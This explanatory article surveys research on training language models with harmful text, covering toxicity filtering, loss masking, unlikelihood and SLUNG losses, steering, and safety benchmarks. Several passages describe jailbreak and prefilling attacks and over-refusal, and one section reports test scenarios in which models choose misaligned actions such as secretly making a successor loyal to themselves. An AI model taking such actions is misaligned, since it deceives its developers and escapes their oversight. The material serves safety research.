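# Training language models on harmful text so that they recognise and refuse unsafe content

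## What it means to train a model on harmful text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is harmful, meaning that a safety policy would forbid the model to produce it. Examples include instructions for injuring someone and abusive or hateful text, which researchers call "toxic". If a developer trains a model on harmful text, the model may learn to write it, but if the developer removes all of it, the model may fail to recognise it in a user's request.

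Training a language model on toxic text can make it produce toxic text more often. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, extra training on toxic web text and another copy extra training on non-toxic web text. They then had the original and both copies complete each of about 77,000 inoffensive sentence openings 25 times. The original GPT-2 produced something toxic at least once for 48% of the openings. Extra training on toxic text raised the figure to 77%, and extra training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

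The drawback of leaving harmful text out is harder to see, because a model trained on clean data looks well behaved. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had rigorously filtered toxic text out of its training data. Of the five versions they compared, the original was the worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Extra training on harmless sentences from Reddit did not help, but versions whose extra training included toxic posts did better. One billion parameters is tiny by current standards, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how large it is in the models people use. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also warns that simple filtering leaves a model unable to handle unsafe inputs.

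Several methods are meant to avoid the dilemma by keeping harmful text in the training data and changing what the model learns from it. How they do this depends on how training works.

### How a model learns from text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty in training, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If that probability was 50%, the loss is about 0.7; if it was 1%, the loss is about 4.6. An optimisation program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss slightly, and moves on to more text. This process, called next-token prediction, works the same way on an encyclopedia article and a racist rant, so the model learns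 to write both.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this procedure to trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose developers publish everything, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase on more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, these two stages and a short one on long documents took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine.

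A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. Preference training uses comparisons, in which a person or another model has judged one answer to a request better than another. The older method trains a separate reward model on these comparisons and uses it to score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, now known as DPO, that needs no separate reward model. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons, much as in supervised learning. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a fixed reference model as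 the baseline.

Safety tuning uses both techniques on harmful requests, and according to Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, most safety work still happens at this late point, after pretraining. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) writes the standard loss for the supervised part as

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,r)\in D} \; \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log P_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

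Here *q* is a harmful request, *r* is a safe answer of *n* tokens (usually a refusal), *D* is the collection of such pairs, |*D*| is the number of pairs, and *θ* denotes the model's parameters. The formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the safe answer, given the request and the preceding tokens. It adds these up for each answer and averages the totals over the pairs. The loss is low when the model gives the safe answers high probability.

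This formula contains no harmful answers. The model reads a harmful request but learns to write only the tokens of a safe reply. In practice, the refusal nearly always comes in the first few words of that reply, a pattern that *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* calls refusal position bias. Standard safety tuning therefore teaches a model how to begin its reply to a harmful request, but gives it no practice in what to do once it has started writing a harmful answer.

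### Four roles for harmful text

Suppose a user asks for a message that will make a classmate ashamed of her singing. A harmful answer might be "People only clap because you've stopped." A safe answer might be "I won't write something meant to hurt her, but I can help you tell her what's bothering you." A developer who has the request and both answers can use the harmful answer for training in four ways.

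Harmful text can be a target for the model to imitate. If the developer counts the loss on an unkind line written in reply to a request, each training step makes that line, and others like it, more probable after such a request. This is the default in pretraining. If somebody posted the line on a forum and no filter removed it, the model learned to predict it like the rest of its training text.

The line can serve as **context to read**. The developer keeps it in the training text but leaves its tokens out of the loss, a technique called loss masking. The loss is computed only on what follows, such as "Her teacher saw the message and asked him to apologise." That sentence is easier to predict for a model that has registered the cruelty of the message. Wang and colleagues used this approach in continued pretraining. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* applies it to safety tuning, where the model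 reads the start of a harmful answer (a harmful prefix) and learns to refuse from that point on.

A developer can train the model to read a harmful line and predict a label such as "bullying", or can put a tag in front of the line as a warning. Gehman and colleagues tried tags on GPT-2. They marked documents as toxic or non-toxic during further pretraining, then started each test with the non-toxic tag. The share of inoffensive openings that led to at least one toxic completion fell only from 48% to 44%. The model still learns the text that follows a tag unless the developer also masks that text.

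Training can use the unkind line as a negative example and lower its probability. One way is an "unlikelihood" loss, which is −log(1 − *p*) for a token to which the model gave probability *p*. This loss is close to zero for a token the model would hardly ever write and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Another way is DPO, with the unkind line as the rejected answer and the safe one as the preferred answer.

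The role of a piece of text depends on which of its tokens count toward the loss and whether training makes those tokens more or less likely. The same text can play any of the four roles, and a single training example can mix them. For instance, Zhao and colleagues count the loss on every token of their training records, including the requests, so their model learns to predict harmful requests as well as the safe replies to them. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that a developer "trained on harmful data" unless they also know which tokens counted.

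### Recognising, refusing and being unable

Training on harmful text could make a model safer in three ways, which discussions of "safe" models tend not to distinguish. The model might recognise that the message about the singing is cruel, it might decline to write it, or it might be unable to write it, even for a user who has found a way around the refusal.

Researchers measure recognition as accuracy in telling harmful text from harmless text. They can ask the model whether a text is harmful, or train a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads). Wang and colleagues trained their probes on 8,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and tested them on 2,000 more. A good score means that the model contains information about whether a text is harmful, but not that it uses this information when it answers.

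Researchers measure refusal by the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Some count stock phrases such as "I cannot", and others have people or a second model read the answers. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) documented it with questions like "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. The problem persists. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that tuning that makes attacks fail more often also makes models refuse more harmless prompts.

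Inability is the hardest of the three to test because someone has to try to extract the harmful answer. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-tuned model give an answer it would normally refuse, for instance by putting the request in a role-play or rewording it to look innocent. In a prefilling attack, the tester leaves the request unchanged but writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tried this on two safety-tuned open models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. As they supplied more of the harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

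That share is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour *y* as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the *N* inputs that an attack method produced, *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the model's answer to one of them, and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Lower is safer. But a low ASR has two possible explanations: the model may have kept refusing under pressure, or it may have had nothing harmful to give.

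Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated a model's ability to produce harmful text from its ability to recognise it. They found the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers and least to ordinary ones, at most 0.001% of the total, and set them to zero. The altered models produced far fewer harmful answers under attack, yet they could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain what was wrong with them. When the researchers disabled refusal as well, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer, so the drop in harmful answers did not come only from extra caution. Further training on harmful examples largely brought the answers back, so the models had not forgotten the subject matter.

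A model can also be unable to help with a harmful request because it never learned the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch after removing documents about biology with possible weapons uses from the training data. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it. They could still use the same information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering the data is therefore no substitute for training a model to refuse, because a model that lacks the knowledge may still help a user who has it.

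A model can also recognise that content is harmful and still not refuse to write it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of jailbroken models and found signs that the models recognised an answer as harmful while writing it, but continued anyway.

### The main tests

Five public tests come up again and again in this research, and they measure different things.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate *ToxiGen*, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups that tests whether a model can recognise toxic text. About half the statements are toxic and half are benign. Some 98% contain no slurs or swearwords, so a list of bad words is almost no use for identifying the toxic ones.

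RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the GPT-2 figures above, measures how readily a model produces abusive text without being asked to. It consists of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and an automatic service called Perspective API scores the model's completions. The scores are rough. Gehman and colleagues agreed with the service on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, and they note that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that merely mentions a minority. A model with a low score may also still be able to write insults on request.

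AdvBench and HarmBench supply harmful requests for measuring attack success rate (ASR). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings that an attacker tries to make the model output exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench is broader. Its 510 behaviours range from cybercrime to harassment, and 110 of them involve images. Zhao and colleagues report results on both benchmarks in their October 2026 paper.

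XSTest tests for over-refusal, where a model refuses safe requests. It has 250 safe questions that use the same words as dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe questions for contrast, such as how to kill a person. The unsafe questions often differ from the safe ones by only a word or two.

Results on the same test are not always comparable across papers. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model may write before scoring begins could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the scoring methods then in use. Earlier papers had used different values, which in their view made comparisons between those papers "effectively meaningless". They fixed the number at 512 tokens for HarmBench.

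## Harmful documents kept in the pretraining data

Developers usually remove some harmful text before pretraining. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company used automated filters to remove sensitive personal data and "not safe for work" material, such as pornography, from the text. It plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm.

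Harmful pages are a small part of the web and hard to pick out. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% of the text in large web collections promotes some kind of harm, such as racial hatred or self-injury. Another 3.4% to 10.6% only discusses such things, as in news reports or pages on suicide prevention. Simple filters confuse the two. For example, a list of banned words will catch a suicide-prevention page that contains "self-harm". Perspective API, the scoring service used with RealToxicityPrompts, found only 51% of the harmful pages in a set of 491 that experts had labelled, and a fifth of the pages it flagged were not harmful. Even the filter that Mendu and colleagues trained for this purpose made most of its false alarms on pages that only reported a hateful incident.

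A filtered collection still contains some harmful text and has lost some harmless text. Developers have mostly accepted these errors in exchange for a better-behaved model, even though filtering can make the model worse at recognising harm.

### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, made the first large comparison. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public datasets, C4 (web pages) and the Pile (web pages, books, research papers and code). For the toxicity experiments, they removed every document that scored above a chosen toxicity threshold on Perspective API. The mildest filter removed 2% of C4 and the strictest 39%. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

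They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text from several datasets, including ToxiGen, and tested how well it told them apart. Models pretrained on more heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity. The model pretrained with the inverse filter had the best results on every dataset. All the models received the same labelled examples, so fine-tuning had not made up for what the filtered models missed in pretraining.

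Filtering also hurt performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. Average scores on a broad set of question-answering tests fell by 2.7% under the strictest filter and rose by 1.7% under the inverse one. Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered models may have done worse because they had less text to learn from. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4 and the average still rose slightly. Toxic documents were also longer and better written than the rest, partly because many books contain strong language and sex, so a toxicity filter removes some good prose.

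The losses in recognition were modest. When the researchers dropped all books from the Pile, the measure of toxic output fell by 6.2% and the recognition score by only 1.3%. A developer who cared mainly about reducing toxic output might well accept that loss in recognition.

### A toy model of overlapping features

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should judge a model's toxicity after all its training is finished, because people rarely use a model straight after pretraining. Earlier research had found that later training tends to bypass the parts of a model that produce toxic text without erasing them. If that knowledge remains anyway, Li and colleagues reasoned, it may be better for the model to have a clear concept of toxicity that developers can then suppress.

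The argument depends on how a network stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept, or "feature", corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and some overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes problems for steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for religion, steering the model away from toxicity will also change how it writes about religion.

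Li and colleagues measure the problem with a number they call entanglement. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

The dot product is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones do.

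When there are more features than dimensions, giving one feature a cleaner direction means more overlap among the others. For example, three features in two dimensions are most evenly arranged 120 degrees apart, where each has an entanglement of 0.5. One feature can have an entanglement of 0 if it is perpendicular to the other two, but those two must then lie along the same line, which gives them an entanglement of 1.

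There is a limit to how well any arrangement can do. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, with *N* greater than *M*, the largest entanglement is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

a result known as the Welch bound. The toy experiment has 12 features in 4 dimensions, which gives √(8/44), or about 0.43. The reasoning behind the formula is short. Take the dot product of every direction with every direction, itself included, which makes 144 products. Their squares must add up to at least *N*²/*M*, here 36. The 12 products of a direction with itself contribute exactly 12, so the squares of the other 132 add up to at least 24, an average of 0.18. At least one of those products must therefore be √0.18 or more in size, which is again 0.43.

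Li and colleagues trained very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) that represented each token with only four numbers. The training data was symbol sequences from three random generators with four states each, which gave the 12 features. One generator supplied less data than the other two. The researchers varied its share and trained ten models on each mixture.

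That generator's features were more entangled than the rest when its data was scarce. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. That average is far above the theoretical minimum of 0.43, so even well-represented features overlapped a great deal. The experiment supports the idea that models represent rare concepts poorly, but it does not show that they represent common ones especially cleanly. A sequence of four symbols is also much simpler than toxicity.

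### Olmo-1B with posts from 4chan

To test the idea on real text, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They treated C4 as clean and 4chan as entirely toxic, which is nearly true of both. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mixture twice.

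Adding toxic data from 4chan did not visibly reduce the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no toxic data and 32.8% with 20% toxic data. When asked directly whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, the models became steadily more accurate as the share of 4chan text increased.

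Li and colleagues next trained a separate probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They used 8,960 ToxiGen texts and compared the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 25%. Average probe accuracy was slightly higher in the model that had seen 4chan text, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 points. That model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which mattered more for what followed because steering works best on such heads.

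The researchers then tried four ways of making the models less toxic: a written instruction to be respectful, steering the 30 selected heads at three strengths, supervised fine-tuning, and DPO. They had each model continue 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective API to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They also recorded each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model's command of language gets worse. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data.

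| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
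| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model pretrained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering gave the most attractive result, cutting its ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 16.3 with almost no loss of fluency, while the clean model's score fell only to 36.3. The DPO result matters more in practice, since developers use DPO far more than steering. With supervised fine-tuning, the toxic data lowered the ToxiGen score by less than two points, so the benefit depends heavily on which treatment follows pretraining.

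Strong steering produced the lowest scores but damaged the model. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.23 corresponds to about 25. The damaged model's text may be harmless partly because its quality is poor.

The same steering strength also reduces the two models' fluency by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare rows with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the toxic-trained model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). On ToxiGen the toxic-trained model still does much better, at 8.2 against 19.8, but on RealToxicityPrompts its advantage disappears, at 14.3 against 13.3. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, which may be why steering works so well on that test.

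Adding toxic data helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest in the models with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15%, only slightly below the score at 10%, and results were worse at 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment and do not offer 10% as a general rule.

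The automated attack published with AdvBench searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the toxic-trained one. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could easily be chance, and it comes from the setting that harmed fluency most. This is weak evidence that toxic pretraining data protects a model against jailbreaks.

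The experiment was small, so its results may not apply to much larger models. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on more than 900 times as many tokens as the largest of these runs. Trillions of training tokens will include plenty of abuse even if only a small fraction gets past the filters, so a model trained on them may form a good concept of toxicity without developers deliberately keeping toxic documents. If the toy model is right, the benefit of keeping them depends on how poorly a language model would otherwise represent toxicity, and nobody has measured that for a model of Beam's size.

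### A test with more text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up on a larger body of text in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as Li and colleagues used. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on material made from harmful web pages, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

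A language model rewrote the harmful pages to explain the danger while keeping the information, and turned the worst pages into harmful requests followed by refusals. Some versions of the training data also included warning tags.

In ordinary use, the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request after pretraining. SafeLM, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, had suggested the same. The models that started on the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and they remained safer than the safe-only model after further training to follow instructions. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the material was introduced earlier, though the effect was slight without tags. Average scores on seven tests of general ability ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, with the safe-only model at 36.1%. Timing made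 no noticeable difference against the automated attack in ordinary use, which does not support the protection that Li and colleagues reported under strong steering.

These results agree with the claim that safe text alone prepares a model poorly, but they do not replicate Li and colleagues' experiment. The safe-only model was trained on neither the refusals nor the harmful subject matter, so it may have done worse because it had not practised refusing. The same doubt applies to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), where models recognised over 10 percentage points more of the unsafe answers when comments on safety appeared in pretraining as well as afterwards. In both cases, the models learned about harm from text that also explained what was wrong with it. No one has tested whether abusive text without such explanations would work as well at this scale.

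### Toxic language and dangerous knowledge

The argument for keeping harmful text is strongest for abusive text. For dangerous technical subjects, such as biological weapons, the evidence favours removing it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this using medicine as a harmless stand-in, because models small enough for their budget learn too little about dangerous subjects to give a clear result.

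Most filters keep or discard whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to mark individual medical tokens, so that they could filter a remark on salmonella out of an article about water-saving greenhouses and keep the rest. They handled the marked tokens either by loss masking, which still let the model read them as context, or by removal, which replaced each one with a blank marker.

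With removal, the largest model tested, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one 30th of the computing power. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, but did about as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology.

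Rathi and Radford tested whether these filtered models had trouble recognising medical text and learning to refuse health questions, as the toxicity findings would suggest. Probes on the filtered models were only marginally worse than probes on an unfiltered model at telling medical tokens from others, and the gap shrank as the models grew. To test refusal, they trained the models to decline health questions and answer general ones, then tried them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of general questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and the one trained on filtered documents refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

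Rathi and Radford attribute the contrast with toxicity to a difference in what the model has to distinguish. A model that has never seen medical vocabulary can recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar, so it only has to separate text like its training data from text unlike it. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic statement also appear in ordinary text and the harm lies in how they are combined. To recognise a hateful statement without slurs, like most of those in ToxiGen, a model needs to have learned something about hatred.

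A further experiment supports this explanation. Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models did poorly on this task, although they had done very well at separating medical text from everything else.

The same difference affects what filtering can achieve. A model without medical knowledge cannot work out the right treatment from everyday vocabulary, but a model can put ordinary words together into an insult even if its training data contained no abuse. The clean Olmo-1B model scored 41.4 on ToxiGen despite being trained on no 4chan posts. When O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist to filter out technical knowledge, it removed about 10% of their training data but did little harm on most tests of general ability. They came to think that filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much.

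It therefore makes sense for developers to filter out dangerous knowledge and to be more careful about filtering out abuse. But recognising a whole subject is enough only if the model should refuse the whole subject. A chatbot that answers questions about vaccines but declines questions about biological weapons has to distinguish between topics within biology, and the filtered models were bad at making distinctions within a removed subject.

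### Documents about the behaviour of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studies less directly harmful text. Web data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on them may learn to predict that an AI assistant behaves this way, and then do so itself.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model received the ordinary data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, which meant dropping 9.3% of the main pretraining documents. Two more received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news stories and research papers, which showed AI systems behaving well under pressure for one model and badly for the other.

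The test gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. A typical misaligned action is for an AI to design its successor to be secretly loyal to itself. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%, while documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Because the researchers had written the synthetic documents around these scenarios, they also tested scenarios that no documents covered. The rates on those were 40% with ordinary data, 22% with filtering and 6% with documents about well-behaved AI. Documents about badly behaved AI made no difference.

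Filtering helped in this case, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. However, its average score on seven tests of general ability dropped by about four points.

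After the same later training, the model that had read extra documents about *misbehaving* AI was less misaligned than the model with ordinary data, which resembles what Li and colleagues found. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. However, they ran each version only once. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the models stayed more misaligned.

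Many of the good examples also describe harmful options, which the AI considers and then rejects. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. Tice and colleagues think this gap is why filtering achieved less, but their filter removed both favourable and unfavourable accounts of AI, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two removals.

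## Losses that let a model read harmful text without learning to write it

Li and colleagues trained their models to predict every 4chan post, then used steering or DPO to suppress what the models had learned to write. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid teaching models to write harmful text. Their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), keeps harmful text in pretraining but changes the loss on it, so the model reads the text without being rewarded for predicting it.

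### How the loss works

SLUNG needs a label for every token in the training data. A classifier marks each token *x<sub>i</sub>* as high-risk (*l<sub>i</sub>* = 1) or low-risk (*l<sub>i</sub>* = 0), and the loss on a document *X* is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, X) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|X|}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]}\,\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\, f_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition beside it holds and 0 otherwise. Low-risk tokens therefore get the ordinary next-token loss. High-risk tokens get a different term, *f*, which must not reward the model for predicting them. Masked SLUNG sets *f* to 0, which is loss masking. Unlikelihood SLUNG gets the unlikelihood loss by setting *f* to log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability.

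For example, the classifier might mark only "stupid" as high-risk in the sentence "He called her stupid and she cried". The table gives the loss on each word for invented probabilities, with each word treated as one token.

| Word | Label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked SLUNG | Unlikelihood SLUNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | low-risk | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| called | low-risk | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
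| her | low-risk | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| stupid | high-risk | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| and | low-risk | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| she | low-risk | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| cried | low-risk | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The methods differ only at "stupid", where the ordinary loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and the unlikelihood loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The direction in which each loss pushes the model matters more than these values. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the ordinary loss raises the score of "stupid" with a strength of 1 − *p*, here 0.8. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss lowers it with a strength of *p*, here 0.2, so it is strong for likely words and close to zero for very unlikely ones. The masked loss has no gradient at this position, but the probability of "stupid" can still drift because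 training on other words changes the parameters that all predictions share.

"Stupid" stays in the text because it helps the model predict "cried". If the sentence had begun "He called her brilliant", "smiled" would be a better guess. To predict "cried" well, the model has to use the fact that the earlier word was an insult. Attention lets it use the activations it computed at "stupid" when it predicts later words. The gradient of the loss on "cried" flows back through attention and adjusts how the model represents "stupid". In masked SLUNG, the activations at a high-risk token receive only this kind of training, so every adjustment makes them more useful for predicting low-risk text.

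When harmful tokens are masked from the loss, the model learns about a harmful passage only what helps it predict the harmless text that follows. An entirely abusive document would teach it nothing, because none of the tokens count towards the loss. The model also learns to write any text that the toxicity classifier passes as harmless. If someone on a forum answers an insult with "lol, so true", the classifier may well pass the reply, and the model would then learn to respond to insults with approval.

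### Earlier uses of the unlikelihood loss

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models repeating themselves. Without it, when a model always chose the most probable next word, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Each training step still rewarded the model for predicting the true next token, but the added loss penalised it for assigning probability to other tokens that had already appeared in the passage.

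Their model thus learned what to write instead of the repeated word. SLUNG penalises the actual next word without training the model towards a replacement. When "stupid" loses probability, the other candidates gain it in proportion to the probability they already have, and those candidates may include "ugly" and "useless".

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the loss to toxic sentences while pretraining a model of 124 million parameters. The model resisted prompts designed to draw out toxic text far better than models trained with any other method they tried. It was also very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage, so it may have been safer partly because it was a poor language model. When they applied the loss to personal information, such as email addresses, the resulting model was the least resistant of all to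 prompts designed to draw out that information.

A model can learn text from penalties alone. The forum post *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* describes a model with 160 million parameters that guessed passwords 13% more often than chance, even though the only training examples containing those passwords discouraged the model from writing them.

These projects aimed to suppress unwanted output. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model would understand the text it had learned not to write.

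### The experiment with Reddit posts

Wang and colleagues took an OLMo 1B checkpoint from shortly before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of training, replacing some documents with Reddit posts from 2023 that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's training data. These posts contained about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total.

A post that fails the filter is rarely abusive throughout. The researchers scored each sentence from 0 to 1 with a classifier that OLMo's developers had used to curate their training data. Harmless sentences (scores below 0.0001) contained 97 million tokens, possibly toxic ones 81 million, and definitely toxic ones (above 0.99) 34 million. The five versions of the model differed in how they treated the three groups. The last column of the table gives perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit posts. Perplexity is the number of equally likely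 tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it was, so lower is better.

| Version | Harmless sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity on harmless Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit only | ordinary loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary loss throughout | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | 17.41 |
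| Masked SLUNG | ordinary loss | masked | masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | penalised | 17.91 |

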